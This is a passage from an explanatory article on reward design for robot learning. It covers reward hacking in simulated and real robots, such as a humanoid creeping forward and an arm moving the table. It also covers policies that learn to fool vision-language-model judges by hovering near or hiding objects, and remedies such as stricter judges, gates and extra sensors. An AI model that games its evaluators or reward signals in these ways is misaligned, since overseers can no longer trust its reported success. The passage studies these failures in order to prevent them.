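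The guarantee covers only the terms that a designer adds as guidance, and it preserves whichever policy was best under the remaining reward, even if that policy is bad. If that reward omits the waist, or if exploiting a simulator bug earns the highest return, the best policy under it is still faulty. The guarantee also concerns only how policies rank, so an algorithm with limited training time may not find the best one.

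The designer also cannot convert every term into potential-based form. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023), a study of walking robots, compares two versions of a tracking reward, which measures how closely the robot follows a command. The direct version rewards good tracking at every step, and the potential-based version rewards improvement in tracking. If following the command is the task and no other term rewards it, converting the term removes the incentive to follow the command, so the designer has to write that term correctly from the start.

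### Why a humanoid crept forward when told to stand still

Bora's humanoid had a fault in a term of this kind. The reward for following a velocity command c was a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped function of the difference between c and the actual velocity v:

$$r = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert c - v\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Designers like this function because it is smooth and always lies between 0 and 1, but a policy trained with it crept forward whenever the command was zero.

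To see why, let v now be the speed at which the robot drifts, and let g(v) be every other effect of drifting on the return. Stepping slightly forward may be easier to balance than standing still, for instance, so g may rise as v increases from zero. The robot in effect maximises

$$f(v) = e^{-v^2/\sigma^2} + g(v)$$

and the slope of this function is

$$f'(v) = -\frac{2v}{\sigma^2}\,e^{-v^2/\sigma^2} + g'(v)$$

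At v = 0 the first part is zero because the top of the bell curve is flat, which leaves only g′(0). If g′(0) is positive, however small, the robot earns more reward by drifting a little than by standing still.

The fix is to add an L1 penalty, λ|v|, that applies only when the command is zero. The penalty grows linearly with |v|, so the slope at zero becomes g′(0) − λ. If λ is greater than g′(0), standing still is better than any small drift.

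Some numbers make the difference clearer. Take Bora's σ of 0.5 and λ of 1.5, and suppose that drifting earns 0.4 per metre per second through better balance (the 0.4 is invented):

| Drift (m/s) | Tracking reward lost | Gain from balance | Net effect | Net effect with the L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.020 | +0.010 | −0.065 |
| 0.1 | 0.039 | 0.040 | +0.001 | −0.149 |
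| 0.2 | 0.148 | 0.080 | −0.068 | −0.368 |

Without the L1 cost, the best speed is about 0.05 m/s. A narrower bell would reduce this speed, but never to zero. When g is a straight line with a small slope k, the best drift is roughly kσ²/2, so halving σ cuts it to a quarter. A narrow bell also gives the robot almost no reward for partial improvement when its speed is far from the command. With the L1 cost, Bora measured drift between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s.

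The usual safety costs would not have penalized the creeping, because a robot that drifts a few centimetres a second in an empty simulator neither falls nor hits anything. Once the designer has noticed the creeping, a separate limit is easier to set than a weighted penalty. The weight λ works only if it exceeds g′(0), which the designer doesn't know. Without knowing g′(0), the designer could limit average drift under a zero command to, say, 0.02 m/s, and constrained training would adjust the penalty until the robot met that limit.

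### A test that no policy could fail

Bora found another fault outside the reward. The training used a curriculum, a schedule that makes the task harder as the robot improves, with a gate the robot had to pass before each increase. For an exercise in lifting one leg, the gate averaged the joint-angle errors, relative to a reference motion, over ten joints and the whole movement. If the average was below 0.25 radians, the curriculum raised the height of the lift.

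The robot kept both feet on the ground. Its lifting hip missed the target by 59 degrees (about 1.03 radians), but the logged error, averaged over ten joints and the whole movement, was only 0.06 to 0.07 radians. The hip was off for about 30% of the movement, so it added only about 1.03 × 0.3 ÷ 10 = 0.03 radians to that average. By the same arithmetic, if the other nine joints were perfect, the hip could miss by 8 radians, more than a full turn, and still pass. The schedule raised the difficulty seven times, each time about as soon as its rules allowed.

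Requiring the robot not to fall did not help, because the robot met that requirement by standing on both feet and not attempting the task. This was the closest the study came to testing a separate safety criterion. Bora's replacement gate uses the largest error among the joints that should move and checks that the foot has left the ground. The foot must carry less than 1 newton for part of the swing and reach a minimum height. The force check matters because the height reading alone had also been misleading. During training, the height reading reached 61 to 69% of its target, but only because the random variation that training adds to the actions tipped the foot onto its toe.

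The robot never learned the lift because the hand-written reference motion put its centre of mass 21 centimetres to the side of the supporting foot, so a robot that followed it exactly would have toppled. Bora made seven changes to the rewards, starting positions and exploration, and none produced a lift. Leaning the supporting leg by 20 degrees brought the centre of mass to within 2 centimetres of where it needed to be. The robot could then hold its foot clear of the ground for the whole motion just by playing back the corrected reference. Rearranging the objectives could not have achieved this, because the original motion was physically impossible.

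### Faults in the simulator and the equipment

In other cases the reward is reasonable, but the designer has made a wrong assumption about the robot's environment. A 2019 video by the programmer Code Bullet shows a simulated walker that hooks its legs together and slides along the ground. Krakovna's list attributes this to a physics engine quirk that produces phantom forces when one leg clips into the other. A penalty for self-collision might have discouraged this, but only if the engine registered the overlapping legs as a collision.

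In 2018 a user named Chopra filed a bug report about FetchPush, a simulated task in which an arm slides a block to a target on a table. The trained arm had moved the table instead. According to OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research*, the default reward in these tasks is −1 until the object is within some tolerance of the goal, and 0 after that. Farama's documentation defines the goal as a three-dimensional point in space. The designers had assumed that the table would stay still, but when it moves, the block moves with it and can reach that point without sliding. This reward has no shaping terms and measures the block's position correctly, so keeping rewards simple does not remove every loophole.

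An ordinary safety cost would have worked here, such as Fan and colleagues' limit on shifting objects that aren't part of the task. But the limit would have to cover the table, and a designer who thinks of furniture as fixed may leave it out.

Ecarlat and colleagues deliberately disabled a robot arm's gripper in a 2015 experiment, and the arm learned to hit a box so that the impact forced the gripper open. A limit on contact force would probably also have prevented this, depending on how hard the arm had to hit. The case appears in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes about algorithms that improve designs by mutation and selection.

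Lehman and colleagues also describe a case in which the safety measurement itself failed. In 1997 Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design a controller that brakes aircraft as they land on a carrier, and scored it partly on how little stress it put on the aircraft and the pilot. The algorithm almost immediately found solutions with nearly perfect scores, but they applied forces so large that the number overflowed and was sometimes recorded as zero. Making force a separate objective would not have helped, because the recorded force would still have been zero.

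Something similar happened on real hardware in 2018, when a hobbyist who posts as Custard Smingleigh connected a neural network to a Roomba vacuum cleaner. The hobbyist rewarded it for speed and penalised it for hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers at the back. A separate limit on collisions, based on the same sensors, would also have missed these collisions.

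Bora's study shows that a fall rate can mislead even when the simulator counts every fall correctly. To test how well the humanoid resists a shove, Bora restarted many simulated copies together and pushed them all at the same moment. A push of 0.5 m/s from one side knocked over 88% of them, but a push of 2 m/s from the same side knocked over only 50%. The copies had been walking in step, so each push hit all of them at the same point in their stride, and simulating more of them would not have corrected the result. When Bora randomised the timing, the fall rate while walking rose steadily with the strength of the push, from 3% to 47%.

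Krakovna's list includes two more cases of robots exploiting hand-written rewards. In 2004 Vamplew rewarded a small Lego robot for staying on a marked path, and it learned to shuffle backwards along a straight section instead of following the curve ahead. In a 2019 simulation, an agent was supposed to stack two blocks so that one stayed in contact with a sensor on a wall. It found a way of pressing the block against the sensor that kept the sensor active after contact had ended, much as Hovering does with the invented cup counter. The list also includes a simulated hand that fooled a human judge by moving between the camera and the object, but that case exploited an error in the human's judgment rather than a hand-written reward.

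### Which cases a safety cost would have stopped

| Case | Most relevant safety cost | Would it have stopped the loophole? | More direct remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid twists its waist | Joints near their stops | Partly; the waist settles just inside the limit | Reward a target angle |
| Humanoid creeps forward | None | No | Add an L1 cost |
| Humanoid keeps both feet down | Falls | No; standing is safe | Check peak error and foot contact |
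| Arm flips the brick | Contact force | No; a gentle flip is safe | Measure from the right point |
| Bicycle rides in circles | Falls | No; circling is stable | Use potential-based shaping |
| Lego robot reverses | None | No | Reward forward progress |
| Walker hooks its legs | Self-collision | Unclear; the faulty simulator would measure it | Repair the physics |
| Arm moves the table | Disturbance of other objects | Yes, if it covers the table | Fix the table in place |
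| Arm forces its gripper open | Contact force | Probably | Lock the gripper |
| Agent tricks the wall sensor | None | No | Repair the sensor |
| Controller brakes too hard | Contact force | No; the reading was zero | Repair the overflow |
| Roomba drives backwards | Collisions | No; it had no rear bumper | Add a rear bumper |

A safety cost would probably have stopped two of the twelve cases, the moved table and the forced gripper, and would have improved the waist case. Its effect on the hooked legs is unclear, and the other eight cases would still have happened. These judgments are based on how each case worked, not on experiments, and a reader with a broader definition of an ordinary safety cost could reasonably change one or two.

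The count is low mainly because most of these behaviours are harmless, and a safety cost can only discourage a loophole that requires something unsafe, such as a hard impact or a displaced table. The direct remedy was a better reward term in four cases, a repair to the simulator or equipment in six, and a better measurement of what the robot was doing in two.

### How far the catalogue can be trusted

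The tally from Krakovna's list doesn't measure how common each fault is, because nobody knows how many rewards researchers have written or how many of those produced the intended behaviour. For the same reason, two out of twelve doesn't estimate the share of loopholes that safety costs would prevent.

The cases are also selected for surprise. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 of them as a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody would send in an anecdote about a robot that breaks a cup by moving too fast, because it is neither funny nor surprising. The collection may therefore under-represent loopholes that safety costs could stop. Lehman and colleagues also note that researchers usually fix such bugs and move on without publishing them, so the collection must omit many ordinary cases of gaming. A fault like the twisted waist, which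 improved the logged numbers, might never be reported because nobody noticed it.

Most of the cases happened in simulation, where a robot can practise millions of times without breaking hardware. Some of these loopholes would not work outside simulation. A real robot with hooked legs would gain no phantom force and would fail to walk, so the designer would have wasted the training. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the cases matter anyway, because a simulator bug is one kind of false assumption about the environment, and designers also make false assumptions about the real world. The Roomba and the Lego robot support this point, though both are small projects and the only source for the Roomba is a social media post.

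The humanoid study is more detailed than anything in the list, but its one author trained a single series of policies from one random seed, entirely in simulation. The difference in fall rates between the twisted and corrected policies, for example, could be partly chance. The derivations don't depend on the seed, because a Gaussian kernel is flat at its peak on any robot and an average over ten joints always hides most of an error in one of them. It would take experiments on more than one humanoid to establish how often other robots have an incentive to exploit these weaknesses, and how strong that incentive is.

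## When the judge of success can be fooled

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used human feedback instead of a written reward to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. People judged videos of its attempts, a reward model learned to predict their judgments, and the hand was trained on those predictions. Krakovna and colleagues recount that the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which fooled the evaluators into thinking it was grasping the object.

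A reward model learns mistakes like this from the people who train it. It can also make new ones when the robot does something the training videos never showed. More feedback can correct the model where it has generalised badly, but would not have helped with the hovering hand if the evaluators had kept watching through the same camera.

Many researchers have since replaced the human evaluators with a vision-language model, which takes in images and text. This makes it practical to score every attempt, or even every moment of an attempt.

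### From pass or fail to progress scores

The simplest reward model is a success classifier. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) uses one that takes an instruction, such as "pick up the nut and place it onto the peg", and five frames of an attempt. It returns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Other models score progress. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained to grade the end of an attempt from 1 to 5. A 1 means nothing relevant to the goal has changed, a 3 means good progress that misses a major requirement or several smaller ones, and a 5 means the final state meets every requirement.

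Progress scores, like shaping terms, reward the robot before it can finish the task. Lee and colleagues tested their benefit on three simulated tasks. They fine-tuned a vision-language model to predict either success or progress, and used each version to improve a partly trained policy. Predicted progress worked nearly as well as the simulator's record of success, while predicted success worked clearly worse.

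### How training finds the judge's mistakes

Suppose a robot succeeds in a share p of its attempts. Let t be the share of successes that the judge accepts, and f the share of failures that it accepts by mistake. If each accepted attempt earns 1, the average reward is

$$\bar r = p\,t + (1-p)\,f$$

With t and f fixed, more successes raise the average only if t is greater than f. If f is greater, the robot raises the average by failing more often.

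But f changes during training. It is an average over the failures that the robot currently produces, and some failures fool the judge more often than others. Suppose an untrained arm makes 100 failed attempts, and the judge accepts five in which the gripper happened to hide the object. Only those five are rewarded, so the learning algorithm makes hiding the object more likely, and the judge accepts more failures in the next batch. A judge that wrongly accepts 5% of failures before training may accept nearly all of them afterwards, even though the judge has not changed.

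False negatives, where the judge rejects a real success, slow learning, or stop it if the judge never accepts a success. They don't build up as false positives do, and they don't give the robot a wrong behaviour to pursue.

Gumbsch and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulated arm that had to put a nut on a peg. The only reward came from a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which judged every time step. The judged reward rose over five training runs, but the arm never completed the task.

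The judge's error rates help explain why. The researchers took three successful demonstrations, cut each one off at every possible time step, and asked the model whether the nut was on the peg yet. It accepted 5.3% of the clips in which the task was unfinished (f), but only 0.6% of those in which the arm had finished (t). The reward therefore favoured unfinished attempts from the start, so a better learning algorithm would not have helped. These rates come from competent demonstrations and may have been different on the arm's own clumsier attempts.

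### Robots that learn from a judge alone

Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested how much a robot can learn when a judge supplies all of its reward in *SOLE-R1*. They used 40 tasks, such as opening a drawer, pressing a button and picking up a can, in four simulation suites and on a real arm. Each policy started with random actions and learned without demonstrations, true rewards or any signal of real success.

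The researchers built their own judge, SOLE-R1, from an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model. At each step, it receives the goal, the first frame, the most recent frames and its own previous estimate. It writes a short account of what has changed and then a progress score between −100 and 100, which the program clips and rescales into the reward. The reward at each step depends on the score itself, not on how much the score has risen, so the robot can keep collecting reward for as long as it stays in a state that SOLE-R1 scores too highly.

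Robots that learned from SOLE-R1 reached at least 50% success on 24 of the 40 tasks. With OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge, robots reached that rate on 7 tasks, and with Google's Gemini on 5. Robots trained with several specialised reward models, including Lee and colleagues', almost never succeeded outside one of the simulation suites.

To find out why robots failed, Schroeder and colleagues compared perceived success with true success on each task. Perceived success is the highest progress the judge reported in each attempt, averaged over attempts. True success is the highest true reward, averaged the same way. If perceived success is high and true success is low, the robot has gamed the judge. If both are low, the judge has correctly withheld reward but given the robot too little guidance to learn from.

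Most failures under GPT-5 and Gemini were of the gamed kind, and most failures under SOLE-R1 were of the other. The researchers also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and sorted the failures by the judge's main error:

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief event, such as a first contact | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Could not tell the object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% |
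| Gave credit for looking close to the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Reported a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

The general models often treated a hidden object as a lifted one, or a gripper near an object as a grasp. Robots learned to produce these errors by moving objects or their wrist camera, which supplied one of the two views.

SOLE-R1 was harder to fool, but robots that learned from it still had success rates below 50% on 16 tasks. SOLE-R1's designers ran the comparison themselves, and each real-robot result comes from a single training run. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025, and newer general models may make fewer of these mistakes.

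### Judges that have only seen success

Much of SOLE-R1's resistance to gaming came from the failures in its training data. Schroeder and colleagues created these failures by inserting random actions into expert demonstrations in a simulator, and calculated the true progress from the distances between the gripper, the object and the goal. They then trained another version without the failures, using only expert videos, some with short segments played in reverse so that progress did not always increase.

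Gaming increased substantially with this judge. Robots learned to hover near the target, to line up with it, or to hide their failure from view. In expert videos, a gripper that comes close to a handle nearly always goes on to grasp it, so training only on such videos does little to teach a model to tell the two apart. Reversed clips do not help much, because they show a competent grasp being undone rather than a failed grasp.

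The judge also became easier to game without general training on spatial relations and on changes between images. Removing the written reasoning from its training mostly made its scores flatter and noisier, so more robots failed to learn at all.

Lee and colleagues found a similar benefit from failures when they measured accuracy. Most large collections of robot videos consist of successful demonstrations, so the researchers created failures by pairing videos with instructions they did not fulfil or cutting them off before the robot had finished. On a benchmark of 2,831 attempts with human-checked grades, their smaller model was off by 0.845 grades on average, compared with 1.450 without the manufactured failures.

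### Why average accuracy is not enough

More accurate judges usually train better robots. In Lee and colleagues' simulated tasks, accuracy on held-out attempts had a correlation of 0.83 with the success of the resulting policies. They then tried three sources of reward on a real WidowX arm, starting from a policy that rarely succeeded, and measured success over 20 trials:

| Source of reward | Move toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
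|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics, had an average error of 0.906 grades on the benchmark, compared with 0.665 for RoboReward 8B. That difference looks small next to the difference in results, but some of the individual errors were large. The Google model gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and only 2 out of 5 to one in which the drawer opened. It also gave 5 out of 5 when the arm held the monkey above the towel without putting it down.

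Lee and colleagues asked the model to describe these videos in detail. It identified the drawer, the handle and the label on a can in the background. It also described the fingers closing around the handle and pulling, and the monkey being placed on the towel, neither of which had happened. The model seems to have filled in how such a scene normally ends. A robot that learns from this judge can get the highest score by stopping just above the towel. The policy trained on the judge's scores succeeded in only 2 of 20 trials on that task, though Lee and colleagues do not report whether it had learned to hover.

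Average accuracy also does not predict some of Schroeder and colleagues' results. RoboReward 8B came first of 22 models on Lee and colleagues' benchmark and GPT-5 came third, yet neither could teach many of the 40 tasks to a robot that started from random actions. The tests differ in several ways. RoboReward grades whole attempts, and Lee and colleagues used it to improve a policy that was already partly competent. A policy that starts from random actions produces many strange failures, few of which appear in a fixed set of videos, and over a long training run it can find the ones that its judge marks as successes.

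### Making the judge stricter

Since false positives do more damage than false negatives, designers can accept more of the latter to get rid of the former. Gumbsch and colleagues do this by rewriting the instruction. A second vision-language model looks at the judge's mistakes on a few demonstrations and proposes a new wording, and the program keeps the wording if it raises

$$\text{share of non-successes rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of successes accepted}$$

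The program repeats this 100 times, in ten separate runs, and uses the best instruction to train the robot. Because of the small weight of 0.01, a false positive lowers the score far more than a missed success does, but a judge that rejects everything still scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. The researchers use several runs because a run that settles on such a judge rarely moves on to a better one.

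These are the judge's error rates on the demonstrations, before and after rewriting:

| Task | Successes accepted | Non-successes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Put a nut on a peg | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% |
| Move a can | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% |
| Fit a square nut | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% |

When f is zero, the average reward is p × t, which rises with real success however small t is. A judge that recognises one success in seven can therefore still guide the robot's learning, although the robot needs more attempts. Policies trained with the rewritten instructions did better in simulation. On a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the rewritten instruction led to about the same success rate as a hand-written test of success, and about a 20% higher rate than the original instruction after 100 attempts.

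The zeros in the table come from only three successful demonstrations per task. They show that the judge no longer marks a half-finished task as finished, but not how it responds to a robot that has had thousands of attempts to find its errors. Some of the new instructions also have odd requirements. One for pushing a mug under a coffee machine requires a small green dot near the spout, and one for closing a box requires the robot to lift the box off the table. These features accompany success in the demonstrations, so they are also proxies for it.

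Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, made their judge stricter by raising a threshold. They improve a vision-language-action model partly on imagined attempts, which a learned simulator generates as video. A vision-language model answers whether each attempt succeeded, and the robot's policy learns to imitate the ones it accepts. At first the judge accepted too many failures, so the researchers began to count an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. They compared the two rules on 40 attempts that they had labelled by hand:

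| Rule | Successes accepted (of 22) | Failures accepted (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct yes or no | 15 | 8 |
| Probability of "yes" above 0.8 | 10 | 2 |

The stricter rule raised the share of accepted attempts that were real successes from 65% to 83%. It also discarded five more real successes, but this matters little when the simulator can generate 500 attempts per task.

The benefit depends on how often the robot succeeds. Guo and colleagues' robot initially drew a complete circle in 22% of attempts. If the judge's error rates were the same for that task, real successes would make up 30% of the accepted attempts under the direct rule and 54% under the stricter one, so the policy would still be imitating many failures. Average success over five tasks still rose from 46% to 87% after two rounds of training, compared with 75% for a policy that imitated only real successful attempts. Guo and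 colleagues did not measure how much of this gain came from the threshold.

The researchers' simulator had the same weakness as a judge trained only on successes. After training on expert demonstrations, it showed a successful outcome for 11 of 20 interactions that had failed in reality. When they added the robot's own attempts, including failures, to the training data, that number fell to 1.

Two rounds of imitation leave little opportunity to exploit a judge's errors. A longer search could find failed attempts that score above 0.8. A higher threshold would make them rarer but might not eliminate them.

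### Separate scores and a gate

Another approach is to split the judgment into parts, so that a good score on one part cannot hide a failure on another. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, applied this to training world models, which are video generators that take an opening image and an instruction and predict what a robot following the instruction would look like. Here the generator itself is the policy, and it is rewarded for the finished video.

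Li and colleagues first trained such a model with two ordinary metrics for generated video, VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex, but video quality hardly improved. In some high-scoring videos, blur or shadows hid physical defects. Others showed almost no movement, simplified the background, or broke the laws of physics while superficially matching the instruction.

Their replacement gives three separate scores: T for the task, P for physical plausibility and V for visual quality. It combines them as

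$$R = (0.70\,T + 0.20\,P + 0.10\,V)\,(0.5 + 0.5\,P)$$

By itself, this formula still lets a video's appearance make up for failure at the task. A clear, plausible video of a failed task (T = 0, P = 1, V = 1) scores 0.30, while a video of partial success with major physical and visual defects (T = 0.45, P = 0.25, V = 0.3) scores only 0.25.

Li and colleagues therefore add a gate. If the evidence shows that the task failed, or if the video does not show enough to justify credit, the reward is zero regardless of the other scores. The failed video now earns 0, and the partial success still earns 0.25.

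They tested the system on 60 videos that deserved no reward, with either of two vision-language models, Doubao 2.1 Pro or Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, as the judge. The table shows how many of the 60 received a positive reward:

| Version of the judge | Doubao | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Model scores the video directly | 50 | 57 |
| Adds a structured report with fixed scores | 47 | 52 |
| Also breaks the task into requirements | 53 | 52 |
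| All components except the gate | 48 | 51 |
| All components and the gate | 0 | 3 |

VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex gave all 60 videos a positive reward. Of 20 other videos that showed real progress, the full system gave a nonzero reward to all 20 with Doubao and to 19 with Qwen, so the gate did not achieve its result by rejecting everything.

So splitting the judgment did little until failure on the task could block the other scores. But the count exaggerates the gate's advantage, because a reward of 0.05 counts as just as wrong as one of 0.9. Without the gate, the formula gives even a failed video with major defects 0.05. Li and colleagues also had Doubao assess whether each reward was reasonable given the video, and by that measure the gate made much less difference. It raised the number of reasonable rewards, out of 180, from 174 to 178 with Doubao as the judge and from 152 to 159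 with Qwen. The two ordinary metrics produced 35 and 42 reasonable rewards.

The evidence has other limits, which Li and colleagues mostly acknowledge. Automatic labels, not human ones, determined which videos deserved no reward, and the researchers had used the same videos to develop the system. Training with the full system improved three world models by 0.8 to 3.1 points on a 100-point test of what their videos show, but the researchers did no matching run without the gate, so it is unclear how much the gate contributed. It is also unclear how well the gate keeps working when a generator trains against it for a long time.

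### Several scores, one camera

A gate can fail when the judgment that controls it is wrong. If a hovering hand looks like a successful grasp, the task score is high and the gate stays open. The physical score may also be high because nothing in the picture looks impossible, and the visual score may be high because the picture is sharp. All three scores come from the same video, so they all miss anything the video does not show.

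Suppose, for illustration, that three judges each mistakenly accept 10% of failures, and the robot earns reward only if all three accept. If their errors are independent, all three accept 0.1% of failures. Now suppose the gripper hides the object in 8% of failures, which always fools all three judges, and other, independent errors bring each judge's rate up to the same 10%. All three now accept about 8% of failures, 80 times as many, although each judge is as accurate as before. Training can then raise that figure much further by teaching the robot to hide the object more often.

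Li and colleagues' system has two safeguards against this. It gives no credit when it cannot verify something essential, which works if the model detects that its view is blocked. It also has the model describe the video before seeing the instruction, so that the instruction does not influence the description. Without this step, 6 of the 60 videos got a positive reward with each model, compared with 0 and 3 for the full system. But Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 described a grasp and a placement that had not happened when given a request that did not name the task, so hiding the instruction does not prevent every error of this kind. The system also uses one tool to track motion and another to flag surprising changes, but both analyse the same video as the model.

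A signal with different weaknesses helps more. A fixed second camera, which the robot cannot move, can show what the gripper hides from the first, and force sensors or a scale do not depend on a view. These signals are still proxies. For instance, the hand-written test in Gumbsch and colleagues' lid experiment checks the position of the robot's hand rather than the lid's, which is adequate only while the hand is holding the lid. But a robot has fewer ways to fool a camera and a scale at once than to fool either one alone.

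A limit on harm is not a signal of this kind. In the cup-placing example, Hovering fools the sensor without making any hard contacts, so even with a limit of zero hard contacts it would still beat Slow, with 20 counted placements a minute against 6. Schroeder and colleagues still recommend external constraints for real robots, because a robot exploiting its judge can also cause damage. Those constraints need their own sensors, since a vision-language model that scores harm from the same camera can miss whatever the gripper blocks from view.

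Suppose the designer puts a scale under the rack to count real placements by weight. If the reward is the average of the two counts, Hovering earns (20 + 0) / 2 = 10, the same as Fast. If the reward is the smaller of the two counts, Hovering earns 0, Fast 10, Medium 7.5 and Slow 6. A limit on hard contacts is then useful, because the behaviours that still earn reward all place cups and differ in how roughly they do it.

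## How a weighted sum lets task reward pay for harm

With a scale under the rack, Hovering no longer pays, and the arm's remaining behaviours all place cups. The designer still has to discourage hard contacts. The usual way is to subtract a fixed amount w for each one:

$$R = \text{placements} - w \times \text{hard contacts}$$

The weight w sets how many placements offset one hard contact. If w is 3, training favours any behaviour that gains more than three placements for each extra hard contact.

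### The price of a hard contact

These are the rewards per minute at five different weights:

| Penalty per hard contact (w) | Fast | Medium | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 6.3 | 6 |
| 8 | 6 | 5.1 | 6 |
| 12 | 4 | 3.9 | 6 |
| 16 | 2 | 2.7 | 6 |

Going from Slow to Fast adds 4 placements and 0.5 hard contacts a minute, or 8 extra placements for each extra hard contact. Fast therefore gets a higher reward than Slow when w is under 8.

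Medium is not the best behaviour at any weight, because it beats Slow only if w is under 5 and Fast only if w is over 12.5. A designer who would accept 0.3 hard contacts a minute in return for 1.5 more placements can't get that result by adjusting w. When w passes 8, the best behaviour changes from Fast, with 0.5 hard contacts a minute, to Slow, with none. This is an example of a proven general limit on weighted sums.

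A fixed weight also sets no upper limit on harm. Suppose new motors let Fast place 13 cups a minute with the same 0.5 hard contacts. Fast now scores higher than Slow for any w below 14. A designer who had set w to 10 used to get Slow and now gets Fast, although the reward function hasn't changed. A limit of 0.3 contacts a minute would exclude Fast with either set of motors.

The trade can be right. If one hard contact in twenty chips a cup, and a chipped cup costs as much as 200 placements bring in, then each contact loses the value of 10 placements on average, and w = 10 gives the right answer with both sets of motors. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) defends weighted sums on these grounds. People want a car to save fuel and avoid collisions, and if the weight on fuel is correct, it will hardly affect how often the car crashes. A weighted sum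 becomes a problem when nobody has worked out the exchange rate, or when the designer would not accept the harm for any amount of task reward.

### How many trips pay for one crash

Researchers can calculate the exchange rate in a reward without training anything. Knox and colleagues did so for self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail, nine of which allowed the calculation.

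A study of nine reward functions for driving compared three outcomes: the car arrives, it crashes halfway, or it stays parked. Nearly everyone would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain crash, but seven of the nine functions scored the crash higher. This can happen if the reward for completing half the journey is larger than the penalty for crashing.

The other two put the outcomes in the right order, but the order doesn't show how much risk they accept. For that, Knox and colleagues calculated an indifference point, the success rate p at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

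$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrive}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

where G is the total reward for each outcome. Suppose arriving earns 1, staying parked earns 0 and crashing earns −10. Then p is 10/11, so ten successful trips pay for one crash. If each trip is 10 kilometres, this reward approves of any car that drives at least 105 kilometres per crash, counting the half trip that ends in the crash. To demand 100,000 kilometres per crash, the designer would have to make the crash penalty about 10,000 times the reward for a trip.

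Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car could score as acceptable while crashing 2,000 times as often as the researchers estimate a drunk American aged 16 or 17 does. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from police-reported collisions and an approximate multiplier for alcohol, one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, and the calculation leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used. But these problems are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

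The way researchers choose weights may explain the result. All eight research groups that described their reward design to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the learned driving was satisfactory. A weight chosen this way depends on the algorithm and the length of training, and it may imply an exchange rate that nobody would have accepted if asked directly.

The same check works for the cup-placing arm, where staying still is the equivalent of parking the car and earns 0. Fast earns more than 0 until w reaches 20. With w = 15, training would favour Slow, but if Slow were unavailable, Fast would still earn more than staying still, despite making a hard contact every two minutes.

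### Why a heavy penalty can leave a robot standing still

If the penalty for harm is too small relative to the task reward, the obvious remedy is to increase it. Knox and colleagues consider the objection that a larger penalty could keep a car from ever learning to drive, because while it still crashes often, it may get the most reward by not moving.

In the cup example, standing still is never the best behaviour, because Slow earns 6 at every weight. But an untrained arm can't yet do Slow. Suppose early in training it flails, placing one cup a minute and making two hard contacts. With w = 10 it earns 1 − 20 = −19, and it could earn 0 by staying still. Moving a little less raises the reward, so the algorithm makes movement less and less likely. The arm ends up standing still, which is a local optimum, a policy that scores better than all similar policies even though a very different one would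 score higher.

Flailing earns more than standing still only if w is under 0.5, and Slow earns more than Fast only if w is over 8, so no fixed weight can both keep the arm moving at the start of training and make it gentle at the end.

The weight on a penalty can change during training. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. Freitag and colleagues apply the same idea in a two-stage curriculum, which trained simulated arms on the task first and added penalties for effort and jerky motion later. The second stage begins once the task reward levels off at 1.5 times or more what random actions earn. The weight on the penalties then rises linearly from zero to its final value over 200,000 steps.

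The program stores the task reward and the penalties separately for every step, so it can rescore old experience whenever the weight changes. The stored values are in effect a vector reward, although the robot maximises only their weighted sum.

Besides the gain on arm tasks, the curriculum raised a mobile robot's rate of reaching its goal from 52.4% to 65.8%, averaged over three weights and two learning algorithms. On twelve simpler control problems, it raised the average task score from 0.419 to 0.594. The timing of the switch mattered little, except that results were worse when it came after only 250,000 steps. Each result comes from three training runs. Freitag and colleagues also mention a 2025 study of autonomous trucks that tried a three-stage reward curriculum and found it largely ineffective.

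The curriculum helps the robot find a good policy for the final reward, but it doesn't change how that reward weighs harm against task performance. If the final weight on hard contacts is 4, a well-trained arm will still choose Fast. The first stage also doesn't discourage harm, which is acceptable in a simulator but could cause expensive damage with a real arm.

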